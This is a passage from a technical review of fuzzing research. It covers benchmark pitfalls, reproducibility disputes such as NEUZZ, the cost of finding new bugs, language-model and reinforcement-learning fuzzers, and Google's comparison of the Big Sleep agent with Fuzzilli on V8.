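With a shared benchmark, the inventor of a fuzzer no longer makes many of these choices. Google released FuzzBench in 2020 as a free service for comparing general-purpose fuzzers. It runs each fuzzer repeatedly on fixed versions of real programs, with the same seeds and equal resources, and measures coverage independently of the fuzzers. It publishes the raw data and a statistical report. Processor fuzzing still needs a service of this kind, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of that field.

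Measuring coverage independently of the fuzzers being compared can change the result considerably. FishFuzz (2023) recorded coverage both in the target program and in the checks that AddressSanitizer adds to it, and kept inputs that reached new parts of those checks, while the other fuzzers discarded them. The comparison then measured every fuzzer with FishFuzz's version of the program. When Schloegel and colleagues repeated this on one program, FishFuzz covered 8.44% more edges than AFL++. With a standard version of the program, its lead fell to 1.69%.

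*Magma* (2020), the benchmark that T-Scheduler and CAROL used, measures bugs instead. It puts vulnerabilities that maintainers had already fixed back into newer versions of the same programs, so testers don't have to guess how many bugs caused a set of crashes. Researchers now consider an older benchmark, LAVA-M, flawed because its artificial bugs are too easy for fuzzers to find.

Both benchmarks have weaknesses. Magma contains only bugs that somebody has already found, some of them probably by fuzzing, so it may be a poor test of whether a fuzzer can find the kinds of bug that every current tool misses. Reviving old bugs is also difficult, and *In the Magma chamber* (2025) deals largely with the problems involved. A fuzzer's average score on FuzzBench can hide large differences between programs. *Program Feature-based Fuzzing Benchmarking* (2025) notes that fuzzers tend to do better on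 particular programs, and that researchers have not yet linked this to features of the code. A team therefore can't yet use a benchmark to predict which fuzzer will do best on its own software.

### Has practice improved?

Schloegel and colleagues provide the best evidence on what changed after 2018. They reviewed 150 randomly selected fuzzing papers, about half of those published at the leading security and software engineering conferences from 2018 to 2023.

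Experiments now run longer. Of the 32 papers in the earlier review, 11 used runs shorter than five or six hours. In the later one, 56% of papers ran at least one experiment for 24 hours, and only 27% used runs shorter than 23 hours. More papers also count bugs. About a quarter did so directly in the earlier review. In the later one, 71% measured the discovery of new or known bugs, though the two reviews defined this slightly differently. About three quarters of the papers now publish their code.

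The statistical analysis in fuzzing papers is still poor. In the second review, 63% of papers used no statistical test, 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, and 55% ran at least one experiment fewer than ten times. Most papers (61%) used no standard benchmark. FuzzBench appeared in 10% and Magma in 4%, although both came out partway through the period the review covers. Eight papers divided computing resources unfairly, and in four of those the new fuzzer got preprocessing time that the authors didn't count.

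Many papers also support their claims with CVEs, which are public identification numbers for vulnerabilities. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs from 35 papers. Developers had fixed or acknowledged 43% of them and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and the remaining 26% were still confidential. In one case, six CVE numbers referred to a single bug. A long list of CVEs is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, particularly when the target is an abandoned project.

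The group then tried to reproduce eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims it checked. One paper was on EcoFuzz, the early bandit fuzzer. Its original evaluation counted the "paths" (AFL's term for saved seeds) found for a given number of runs. The group measured branches covered over time on three programs, and EcoFuzz did worse than AFL and AFLFast, except for one rough tie with AFLFast. EcoFuzz's developers replied that they had designed it to find more paths with fewer runs and accepted that it may cover fewer branches on some programs.

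The FuzzJIT paper reported that its fuzzer achieved up to 33% more coverage of JavaScript engines than Fuzzilli. When Schloegel and colleagues retested the two, FuzzJIT achieved 2% to 12% less coverage. They suspect that the original comparison used an outdated version of Fuzzilli.

We can't use these eight cases to estimate how often fuzzing papers fail to reproduce, because the group chose papers whose evaluations had caught its attention. But several, including EcoFuzz and FuzzJIT, had passed a conference's review of their software, which shows that such formal checks miss a lot.

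Newer work also has problems. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) looked for nine common pitfalls in 72 security papers that use language models. Fuzzing was among the topics with lower average pitfall rates (15–18%), compared with 23–28% for papers on finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

### The dispute over NEUZZ

The most detailed public argument about a learned fuzzer concerns NEUZZ (2019). Like Learch, NEUZZ uses supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. It trains a neural network on inputs the fuzzer has already run, and the network predicts from an input's bytes which edges the program will take.

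The network provides a smooth approximation of the program's behavior. In a real program, changing a byte from 41 to 42 may flip a branch while every other change does nothing, so there is no slope to follow. The network's predictions change gradually, so NEUZZ can calculate a slope, or gradient, for each byte. It then mutates the bytes with the steepest gradients, assuming they most influence the branch. This technique is called neural program smoothing. The network has no examples of edges that no input has reached, so it can help reach them only indirectly.

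The original papers on NEUZZ and related fuzzers reported that these achieved better coverage and found more bugs than conventional fuzzers. Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) tested those claims by comparing several neural fuzzers with AFL, AFL++ and HavocMAB, which uses a bandit to choose mutations. They ran each fuzzer 30 times for 24 hours on each of 23 programs, and they took the cost of the graphics cards into account. The whole study took over 11 CPU-years and 5.5 GPU-years.

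AFL covered more code than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs, and AFL++ did best overall. Nicolae and colleagues concluded that the original claims did not hold, and attributed this to outdated or incorrect experiments in the earlier work and to limits of the method. They also rebuilt NEUZZ as an add-on for AFL++. The new version fixed some practical problems and performed considerably better, but conventional fuzzers still beat it almost every time. The study ends with six guidelines for testing fuzzers that use machine learning.

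NEUZZ's developers rejected this completely. She, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, argued that the main conclusion was "entirely wrong" because of four errors:

- a mistake in how the fuzzer started up in persistent mode, where one process handles many inputs without restarting
- a program crash
- an error in collecting the training data
- an error in collecting the results

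They also objected that the training data was noisy and that Nicolae and colleagues had not cleaned it properly, which would hurt a neural fuzzer but not AFL. After correcting the setup, they reported that NEUZZ consistently beat AFL.

Nicolae and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, and no third group appears to have settled the dispute. The alleged errors are specific and serious, so the figure of 20 out of 23 is no longer safe to rely on. But NEUZZ's own developers ran the corrected test, and it is much smaller, with five runs on each of four programs, or 20 days of fuzzing per fuzzer instead of 690.

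The corrected test also compares NEUZZ only with AFL. The reply offers no evidence on how NEUZZ compares with AFL++, which did best in the disputed study and is the alternative someone choosing a fuzzer today would consider. A carefully configured NEUZZ can probably beat the original AFL on some programs, but its advantage over current conventional fuzzers remains unproven. An outside group with years of computing time may have failed to set NEUZZ up correctly, which also counts somewhat against the method in practice.

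### Why new bugs cost exponentially more

Even a fuzzer reliably measured as twice as fast as AFL++ may not find many more bugs in the same time. Böhme and Falk (2020) showed in *Fuzzing* that finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but finding each additional bug in a fixed time takes exponentially more.

Their model treats fuzzing as drawing balls from an urn. If bug i has a probability pᵢ of turning up in any single run, the expected number of bugs after n runs is

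found(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a program has five bugs, and the chance that a single run of a fuzzer finds each one is one in 10 million for the first, one in 100 million for the second, and so on up to one in 100 billion for the fifth. After 100 million runs, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the first bug and has a 63% chance of having found the second. Adding the small chances for the others gives an expected total of 1.74 bugs. A fuzzer that is twice as fast performs 200 million runs in the same time, which raises the expected total to 2.07. A fuzzer would have to be ten times as fast as the original to find one more bug on average, and a hundred times as fast to find two more.

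The urn model strictly applies only to blackbox fuzzers, whose odds stay the same. AFL and libFuzzer improve their odds by saving useful inputs, so Böhme and Falk also used data from real campaigns: libFuzzer on 263 OSS-Fuzz programs and on a suite of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, and AFL on six larger programs. They simulated thousands of machines by dividing the recorded times, so that an event at minute 60 on one machine counted as minute 30 on two. This assumes no loss from coordination, so real machines would do slightly worse.

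With 512 machines, libFuzzer would need under a minute to crash as many OSS-Fuzz programs as one machine crashed in almost six hours. New discoveries grew much more slowly, and in most tests each doubling of machines added about the same number of new bugs or edges. On the network analyzer Wireshark, going from 8 machines to 64 added no measurable coverage in 45 minutes. But on the XML library libxml2, coverage suddenly began to rise faster, so a long plateau doesn't always mean that a fuzzer has finished.

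A learned method that makes fuzzing faster by a constant factor may find few additional bugs. If each doubling of speed adds one bug to a campaign, a 25% speedup adds about a third of a bug. The speedup is still useful for finding the same bugs sooner, for instance when a project fuzzes each code change for only ten minutes. By the same arithmetic, small coverage gains can be more valuable than they look. If doubling the number of machines would raise coverage by 2%, a method that covers 2% more on the same machines is worth as much as the extra hardware.

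However, the law applies to a single, unchanged fuzzer, and some methods change the odds of finding particular bugs. A constraint solver can raise a chance of one in four billion to near certainty, which no realistic number of extra machines could match. A new harness can reach code that the fuzzer had no chance of reaching before. A learner that only speeds up a fuzzer's existing search is much less useful than one that makes rare bugs easy to find, and an overall speedup figure doesn't distinguish the two.

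The seeds that a fuzzer starts with also affect the comparison. Böhme and Falk removed the seeds that came with the OSS-Fuzz projects because libFuzzer often stopped finding anything new soon after starting with them. FuzzBench's developers also advise against such saturated seeds, since they leave too little to discover for a useful comparison. This is sensible for research, but it means that most published gains come from the early, productive part of a campaign. Those gains may not carry over to a project that OSS-Fuzz has already tested for years.

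### How the main studies measure up

Few of the reinforcement-learning studies meet all of these standards. FuzzerGym used the most repetitions but did not count bugs. T-Scheduler and CAROL used ten runs and real bugs, but both are bandits, which do not plan ahead, so the best-designed tests provide little evidence about whether planning ahead helps. Dr.PathFinder also counted bugs, but in programs written for a contest.

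| Study | Targets | Baseline | Length and runs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing (2018) | One PDF tool | Random choice of the same mutations | 1,000 mutated files | Reward |
| FuzzerGym (2018) | 5 programs | libFuzzer | 24 hours, 25 runs | Lines covered |
| T-Scheduler (2023) | Magma | AFL++, AFL-HIER | 72 hours, 10 runs | Known bugs |
| CLUTCH (2025) | 3 JavaScript engines | The same three fuzzers without CLUTCH | 24 hours, 5 runs | Valid tests, coverage |
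| DeepGo (2025) | 80 lines in 20 programs | Four directed fuzzers | 24 hours, 5 runs | Lines reached, speed, known vulnerabilities |
| Cunha and colleagues (2026) | One PDF tool | AFL++ | 8 hours, a handful of runs | Edges covered |
| HiFuzz (2026) | 2 processor designs | Cascade | 24 hours, one run | Hardware coverage, planted bugs |
| CAROL (2026) | 9 Magma programs | Single fuzzers, three schedulers | 24 hours, 10 runs | Known bugs |

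## Language models inside the fuzzing loop

Most of the learned fuzzers described so far start without any information about the structure of a PDF or an SQL query and have to learn it from rewards. A large language model has already been trained on a lot of code and documentation, so it can often write a valid SQL query on the first attempt. But it is far too slow to choose every mutation. Researchers therefore use language models for tasks that require fewer and better decisions: writing harnesses, producing inputs that random mutation would almost never generate, and exchanging inputs with a fuzzer while it runs.

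### Writing harnesses

In August 2023, Google began using a language model to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz. As Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) explains, a tool called Fuzz Introspector picks out promising code that fuzzing has barely covered. The system prompts the model with that code and details of the project, then runs the harness the model writes. If the harness doesn't compile, the system sends the model the error messages and the model tries again.

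A harness that compiles can still be wrong. In an example from Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), a harness for SQLite tried to open data in a table that did not exist, and the model fixed it by adding code to create the table first. By November 2024 the model also sorted crashes from longer runs into bugs in the project and bugs in the harness. Google had expanded the prompts with type definitions, existing tests and examples of code that calls the function being fuzzed, so the model had less to infer.

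By then, generated harnesses had increased coverage in 272 C and C++ projects by more than 370,000 lines, roughly 1,400 per project. In the most extreme case, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The harnesses found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of them, in OpenSSL, had probably existed for two decades, and Google thinks the existing harnesses could not have found it.

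Another bug was in the cJSON library, in a function that already had a human-written harness. Running a line of code once doesn't rule out a bug in it, since the line may fail only with certain settings or after certain earlier calls. A second harness for the same function can therefore be worth having.

Google's count has grown slowly since. The bug list published with *oss-fuzz-gen*, the code behind this work, contained 30 bugs in June 2026. The list may be out of date, or Google may have moved its effort to other tools.

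Other groups have reported much larger numbers. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of agents that build a whole fuzzing campaign from a library's source code. They compile the library, prepare seeds, write harnesses, run the fuzzer and revise the harnesses when coverage stalls. Two earlier generators needed 8 and 12 hours of manual work for each new library, while FuzzAgent needed none and cost an average of $3.17 per library in model fees. On 20 C and C++ libraries, it covered 45% more branches than OSS-Fuzz and almost three times as many as Google's generator. It also found 102 new bugs, and maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of them.

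Much of the difficulty is in getting past shallow harnesses. Lyu and colleagues describe a generated harness for the compression library zlib that sets up a data stream and calls the compression function. It passes the usual checks because it compiles, runs and reaches the right function. But it never attaches the optional file header, so the code that handles headers never runs, however the input is mutated. To run that code, the harness must first call another function with the stream in the right mode. FuzzAgent gives its agents coverage figures for each file, function and branch, which help them detect missing calls like this one.

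### Crashes that the harness causes

A wrong harness can also waste library maintainers' time. Lyu and colleagues describe a harness for the video library libaom that used one input byte to choose between two image formats, but always reserved memory for the smaller one. When the byte selected the larger format, the library read past the end of the buffer. AddressSanitizer correctly reported an overflow deep inside libaom's code, but the mistake was in the harness.

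Such false alarms can far outnumber real bugs. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes from one generator on 11 projects. The false crashes often happened because the harness called internal functions before the library was ready for them. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, only 0.32% of the bugs reported by the earlier generator PromeFuzz were real. FuzzAgent inspects the program's memory at the moment of the crash before deciding whether the library or the harness is at fault, and 102 of its 128 candidate bugs were real.

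*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes QuartetFuzz, a system that tries to catch the errors before fuzzing starts. It checks that the harness has no bugs of its own, calls functions in an order the library permits, goes through public functions that an attacker could reach, and leads to code where memory errors are possible. An agent then writes inputs designed to break its own harness. Across 23 projects, the group sent 42 bug reports to maintainers, who confirmed or fixed 29, rejected 2, and had given no verdict on the other 11. The published false-positive rate of 4.8% counts those 11 as correct, and excluding them raises it to 6.5%.

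Sheng and colleagues also checked 586 harnesses already in use at OSS-Fuzz and found 53 faults, of which maintainers confirmed 45. Fixing these faults exposed two bugs in the libraries being tested, one of which had been in OpenSSL for over 25 years. So the near-zero false-positive rate that Kilian and Ingram attribute to traditional fuzzing depends on harnesses that people have had years to debug, and some of those still have faults.

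When Sheng and colleagues asked 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about collaborating on AI-generated harnesses, 58% never answered and 10% refused, mostly because of false reports from earlier tools. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, an update from Sheng's team, describes a two-week run that produced 472 harnesses for 58 libraries in and around the Chromium browser. The team filed 30 vulnerabilities, 16 of which maintainers had confirmed by the time of the update, and dropped another 52 crashes after its own checks.

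### A reward for rare coverage

Language models can also write test inputs. This works best for programs that read text with strict syntax, such as JavaScript engines, because random changes to that text mostly produce syntax errors.

But replacing AFL's mutations with an ordinary language model doesn't reliably help. *CovRL* (Eom, Jeong and Kwon, 2024) tried several and found that they made fewer errors than random replacement but sometimes covered less code. This is probably because a language model tends to predict common code, which exercises parts of the engine that the fuzzer has already reached.

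CovRL-Fuzz hides parts of a JavaScript file and has a small language model, with 220 million parameters, fill the gaps. It trains the model to favor files that reach rarely executed code in the JavaScript engine. A file with a syntax error gets a reward of −1, and one with another error, such as using a variable that doesn't exist, gets −0.5. A valid file gets between 0.5 and 1, depending on how rare its coverage is.

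The measure of rarity comes from search engines, which give more weight to a word that few documents contain. Here each location in the engine's code gets a weight proportional to

log(N ÷ (1 + number of seeds that reached it))

where N is the number of distinct locations covered so far. If N is 10,000, a location that 9 seeds have reached counts about ten times as much as one that 4,999 seeds have reached. CovRL-Fuzz adds up the weights of all the locations a test covers, counting each location once, and squeezes the total into the range from 0.5 to 1.

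Unlike the two coverage rewards that Böttinger and colleagues tried, this one neither pays the model for repeating itself nor dries up once the easy discoveries are over. Eom and colleagues compared the options on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with five runs of five hours each:

| How the fuzzer chooses replacements | Invalid tests | Edges covered |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.8% | 53,936 |
| InCoder, an ordinary code model | 49.1% | 47,385 |
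| CovRL-Fuzz's model, untrained | 62.7% | 56,576 |
| With supervised training on JavaScript | 74.9% | 61,947 |
| With a reward for new coverage only | 71.8% | 57,735 |
| With a reward for the share of code covered | 74.2% | 61,331 |
| With a reward for rare coverage | 61.5% | 74,574 |

The two older rewards did no better than supervised training, so the weighting seems to matter more than reinforcement learning itself. Training continues during the campaign, for about 10 minutes every 2.5 hours, and Eom and colleagues counted that time as part of it. They describe the task as a bandit problem because each reward depends on a single mutation, so CovRL-Fuzz doesn't plan ahead either.

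In 24-hour tests on four engines, CovRL-Fuzz covered 8% to 69% more edges than the best of the other fuzzers, which included AFL with a dictionary and several tools made for JavaScript. It found 13 bugs, while the next best found 4. The comparison did not include Fuzzilli, which CLUTCH and FuzzJIT used as a baseline. CovRL-Fuzz also had three graphics cards for its model.

In week-long runs on eight engines, it found 48 bugs, 39 of them previously unknown. None of the 39 was in V8 or JavaScriptCore, Safari's engine. They were all in less widely used engines, which have probably had much less testing.

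### Training a model to flip branches

*R1-Fuzz* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a more specific task. Each prompt contains an input, the source code of the functions that lead to a certain branch, and an instruction to write an input that makes the branch go the other way. A concolic engine gives its solver the same task, but a language model can also use the comments and names in the code. In SQLite, for example, fuzzers kept missing a branch for an unusual kind of query. A comment above the branch described this kind of query, and a model wrote a query of that kind.

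The reward has several levels:

- a fraction from 0 to 1 if the new input never reaches the function containing the branch, depending on how much of the original call path it follows
- 1 if it reaches the branch but goes the same way as before
- 2 if it goes the other way
- 0.1 if the model simply returns the original input

The partial scores matter because a model that succeeded only rarely would otherwise get almost no feedback.

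Lin and colleagues built 16,338 questions from ten programs, including PHP, SQLite and DuckDB, and used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the better ones more likely. On questions held back from training, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 8% to 50%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a much larger model, scored 35%.

During fuzzing, the model runs alongside AFL++. It receives branches that AFL++ has not passed, and AFL++ further mutates its outputs. The model processes one query every 11 to 15 seconds, while AFL++ keeps running at full speed. The figures below come from 24-hour campaigns, with coverage averaged over five runs and gains measured against AFL++ alone.

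| Model running with AFL++ | Average coverage gain | Median gain | Correct answers | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1 |
| The 7B model before training | 21% | 2% | 0.1–10% | 1 |
| The 7B model after training | 36% | 13% | 0.8–23% | 23 |
| o4-mini | 41% | 15% | 0.2–44% | 15 |

The averages are high because of a few programs. On DuckDB, the trained model more than doubled AFL++'s coverage, but on five of the ten programs the gain was 7% or less. The paper's headline figure of 75% comes from a comparison on five programs with libFuzzer and three grammar-based fuzzers, all weaker baselines here than AFL++.

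The bug counts are more impressive. Before training, the model raised average coverage by 21% but found one bug, no more than AFL++ alone. After training, it found 23, more than o4-mini, even though o4-mini covered more code. All the models together found 29 bugs, and developers have confirmed or fixed 24 of them.

Correct answers are much rarer during fuzzing than in the held-back test. This is expected because every test question had a known answer, while the branches that remain during a campaign are those AFL++ could not pass, and some may be impossible to reach. Lin and colleagues also gave every fuzzer the answers to the training questions as seeds, so the model couldn't gain by repeating them. But they trained and tested it on the same ten programs, so the results don't show how well it would do on a program it wasn't trained on.

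### What a machine can check

R1-Fuzz's training took 1,000 steps, each with 128 questions and eight answers per question, or about a million answers. A person who graded one a minute would need over 17,000 hours, but a computer can grade each answer by running the program and recording which way the branch went.

This makes fuzzing well suited to reinforcement learning. Coverage gives frequent feedback, and the model can't get the reward with an answer that only looks right. Crashes are too rare to guide most of the training, and neither CovRL-Fuzz nor R1-Fuzz rewards them, but they are an equally objective test of the result. Automatic rewards can still have loopholes. Without the 0.1 rule, R1-Fuzz's model could have received a reward of 1 every time by copying the input it was given.

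The bigger limitation is that these rewards, like sanitizers, miss logic errors that cause no crash. If a program lets a user read someone else's files, a coverage reward scores that run like any other, and may give a higher score to an input that the program rejects in some unusual way.

A fuzzer can detect some logic errors if it has something to compare the program with. Two JavaScript engines should give the same result for the same calculation, so a difference points to a bug in at least one of them. A program's permission rules usually have no second implementation to compare against, so someone has to write the rules down before a fuzzer can check them.

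### Trading inputs with Jazzer

Such checks can detect more than memory errors. Java prevents most memory errors, but a Java program may still run a system command that an attacker has put in its input. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java based on libFuzzer, has sanitizers that monitor sensitive operations, such as running commands or opening files, and report when an input controls one.

Team Atlanta, which won the US government's AI Cyber Challenge, measured how well this works on 54 vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*). With three processor cores for 12 hours per harness, Jazzer triggered 8 of them. With 50 cores for 24 hours, or 33 times as much computing, it again triggered 8. The extra computing let Jazzer reach three more of the vulnerable operations (29 instead of 26), but it could not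 set off the sanitizer there. Half the targets reached 95% of their maximum coverage within 15 minutes.

Most of the missed vulnerabilities need an input with a precise structure, such as a valid archive containing a certain kind of file name. The group's system, Gondar, uses agents to produce such inputs. It first lists all the sensitive operations in a program and discards those that look harmless or unreachable. In one test, this reduced 8,262 candidates to 383 and kept 52 of the 54 real ones. One agent then reads the code leading to each remaining operation and writes inputs to reach it. When an input reaches the operation, a second agent uses that input and a record of the program's path to try to trigger the sanitizer.

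Every input the agents write goes into Jazzer's queue, including the ones that fail, and any input Jazzer generates that reaches an operation goes to the second agent.

| System | Vulnerabilities triggered, of 54 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 |
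| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 |

Seven vulnerabilities turned up only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes one in Apache ZooKeeper, where the agent produced archives that were almost right and Jazzer's mutations made the last change. Results from fuzzers and language models vary between runs, so repeating the experiment might give a somewhat different number. But a simpler agent with no fuzzer triggered only 16 vulnerabilities, even though Fleischer and colleagues told it where each one was. A version of Jazzer directed at the same locations triggered 12.

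The benchmark probably favors Gondar. Of the 54 vulnerabilities, 20 came from the contest that Team Atlanta won, and the group planted another 15. Some of the models may also have seen descriptions of the public vulnerabilities in training, although Fleischer and colleagues found no such risk for 32 of the 54. Outside the benchmark, an early version of Gondar found three previously unknown vulnerabilities in real projects during the contest, and Gondar has found another since. Like any fuzzer, it still needs a harness that reaches the vulnerable code.

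### What carries over to a new program

The earlier Q-network fuzzers and these systems differ in what they learn and when:

| System | What it learns | When | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing | Which mutation suits 32 bytes of a PDF | During fuzzing | A little, from one half of a file to the other |
| FuzzerGym | A good choice of mutations | Eight hours beforehand, on libjpeg | Higher average coverage on three of four other programs |
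| CovRL-Fuzz | Which JavaScript reaches rare code | During fuzzing | General knowledge of JavaScript |
| R1-Fuzz | How to flip a branch after reading the code | Beforehand, on ten programs | Untested on other programs |
| Gondar | Nothing beyond the model's original training | – | Everything, to any Java program with a harness |

A Q-network's knowledge is hard to transfer between programs because it links particular bytes or edges to rewards. Cunha and colleagues found with seed scheduling that the same position in the coverage map refers to different code in each program. A language model avoids this problem when it works from source code. If it can read one Java program, it can read another, and what it has learned about ZIP archives is useful in any program that opens them.

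The drawback is that Gondar starts every new project with the same abilities, however many it has already tested, and improves mainly when someone replaces the model. CovRL-Fuzz and R1-Fuzz can adapt to their targets through training, but the models they train are much smaller. Eom and colleagues also found that this adaptation can go too far. When they trained CovRL-Fuzz for three passes over the data in each round instead of one, it made fewer errors on V8 but covered 7% less code.

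## AI agents that read code, compared with fuzzers

Gondar's agents pass their inputs to a fuzzer, but other agents look for bugs without one. They read the code, guess where it might fail, and write a test to check the guess. The best-documented of these is Google's Big Sleep, which in 2026 found about as many vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine as a fuzzer designed for such engines.

### From a code change to a crash

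Big Sleep is an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities. In October 2024 it found a memory-safety bug in the database SQLite, and Project Zero (2024) published excerpts from its log. The Big Sleep team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software.

The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, gave the agent the developers' description and the altered lines for each one, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. This is easier than searching a whole program for any bug, because after developers fix a bug, similar bugs often remain elsewhere, and attackers search for them too.

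In the successful run, the agent (based on Gemini 1.5 Pro) read a large change to the way SQLite plans certain queries. It guessed that the code might mishandle some search conditions, and adapted a test that came with the change. The test didn't run because it needed a component missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent searched the source code for a substitute, wrote a new query, and eventually crashed the program.

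SQLite identifies a table's columns by number and uses −1 as a special value for the row's own ID. One function treated −1 like any other column number, which made it write to memory just before the start of an array. The agent had set out to find a slightly different bug, and its original guess was vague, but it explained the cause accurately once it had a crash to examine. The developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

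A fuzzer doesn't need a theory about what might be wrong. It makes up for that by trying many inputs. At 1,000 inputs a second, it tries 3.6 million in an hour, and an agent may spend that long or longer on one idea. The agent, like the fuzzer, needs some sign that a test has triggered a bug. In SQLite, the sign came from a debug assertion, a check that stops the program if a value is out of range. Developers usually leave these checks out of released versions.

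### Why AFL missed it

OSS-Fuzz had been testing SQLite for years, but its harness did not include the component with the bug, and another harness contained an older version without the bug.

Project Zero then gave AFL the same program that Big Sleep had tested. The seeds contained the necessary keywords, but AFL did not find the bug in 150 CPU-hours. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary didn't help much. The team concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only from a seed very close to the crashing query, because coverage was a poor guide to this bug. Coverage was also a poor guide to the bug in the web server that crashed only on the value 4,312.

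The test was short by fuzzing standards, at about six days on one processor core, and AFL is a poor fit for SQL, as Project Zero acknowledged. The team thought that a fuzzer written for the target would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as Big Sleep.

### Six months on Chrome's JavaScript engine

Two years later, *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Big Sleep with that kind of fuzzer, Fuzzilli, on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In *FUZZILLI*, Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023) had aimed the fuzzer at just-in-time compilers, the parts of a JavaScript engine that turn frequently used code into machine code while a page is running. CLUTCH extends Fuzzilli, among other fuzzers.

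Google checks new V8 code with both the fuzzer Fuzzilli and the AI agent Big Sleep. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually picks up a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reads the new changes, and writes a test for any bug it finds. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, which does basic sorting and files reports in Chrome's bug tracker. Groß counted the reports from April to September 2026, the first six months that Big Sleep ran automatically.

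| What counts | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities after removing duplicates and unactionable reports | 37 | 45 |

The lead changes twice. Big Sleep drops from 441 to 95 because many of its early reports concerned V8's configuration. For example, it found that V8's mechanism for blocking unsafe settings didn't work properly yet. Such faults are real but have little effect on security.

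Fuzzilli then loses 79% of its remaining reports, while Big Sleep loses 53%. ClusterFuzz recognizes duplicates by comparing crash signatures, which it derives from the functions that were active when the program crashed. If one bug causes crashes in slightly different places, ClusterFuzz may file several reports for it. Groß describes a Fuzzilli report that ClusterFuzz filed on May 11 and closed the same day because the test no longer crashed V8. No developer had responded to it. Most likely, someone had fixed the same bug under a different report.

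Counting every closed report would therefore have been misleading, so Groß counted a vulnerability only if nobody had marked it as a duplicate or as intended behavior and at least one code fix referred to it. This rule seems sensible, though it could discard a real discovery if the fix mentioned only someone else's report of the same bug.

Groß calls the final result roughly a tie. If each of the 82 vulnerabilities had been equally likely to come from either tool, a gap of eight or more would occur about 44% of the time. The result is still a big change from 2024, when the Big Sleep team expected a specialist fuzzer to do at least as well as its agent.

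V8 is only one target, and an unusual one. Few projects have a fuzzer as specialized as Fuzzilli or as much computing power to run it, so an agent might do better against the fuzzers that most projects use. But most projects also lack an agent backed by Google's resources.

Groß also didn't compare costs. Google has put some work into making ClusterFuzz efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep, and it has not tuned either system to find bugs as cheaply as possible. The two systems could therefore find the same number of vulnerabilities at very different costs per vulnerability.

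### How many bugs both can find

Only 25% of the bugs overlapped. If 25% is the share of all distinct vulnerabilities that both tools reported, the total was about 66, of which both found 16, Fuzzilli alone found 21, and Big Sleep alone found 29.

According to Groß, this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers may fix a bug found by one tool before the other can find it, for example when Fuzzilli reports a bug within hours and Big Sleep has not yet found it. Project Zero therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and estimated that both tools could in principle find roughly 60% of them.

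The 25% measures what the tools contributed as Google ran them, but the 60% is more useful for deciding whether one could replace the other. If Google switched Fuzzilli off, Big Sleep would probably find some of the bugs that Fuzzilli now reports first, but it would still miss a large share of them. Groß recommends that companies use both. The 60% may be somewhat inflated, because descriptions of older bugs can end up in a language model's training data.

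Different agents' findings don't overlap much either. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. Echo gave the models the same instructions and checked their findings in the same way. After it removed repeats, false alarms and unreachable code, 446 findings became 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, only one appeared in all three models' findings, 20 appeared in two models' findings, and 100 appeared in only one model's findings.

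These were potential issues rather than confirmed vulnerabilities, so the test isn't directly comparable with the one on V8. But it suggests that a low overlap is weak evidence of a deep difference between fuzzing and reading code, because adding a second model might also turn up many new bugs. Even the same model can find different bugs on different runs, which is why Google scans Chrome's code repeatedly.

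### What each approach misses

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that fuzzing is still especially good at finding bugs that involve distant parts of a program or a combination of seemingly unrelated operations. This makes sense because a fuzzer combines features that nobody would think to use together. An agent usually starts with one piece of code and a particular suspicion. It can follow connections to other files, but not all of them in a program as large as Chrome.

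Bugs that don't cause a crash are much harder for a fuzzer to find. In early 2026, a Google agent built on Gemini found a flaw in Chrome that had gone unnoticed for more than 13 years. Chrome isolates the process that displays a web page, so an attacker who takes it over can't reach the rest of the computer. The flaw let a compromised process trick the browser into reading local files. As with other broken permission rules, a tool can recognize this bug only if it can determine which process should be allowed to request the files.

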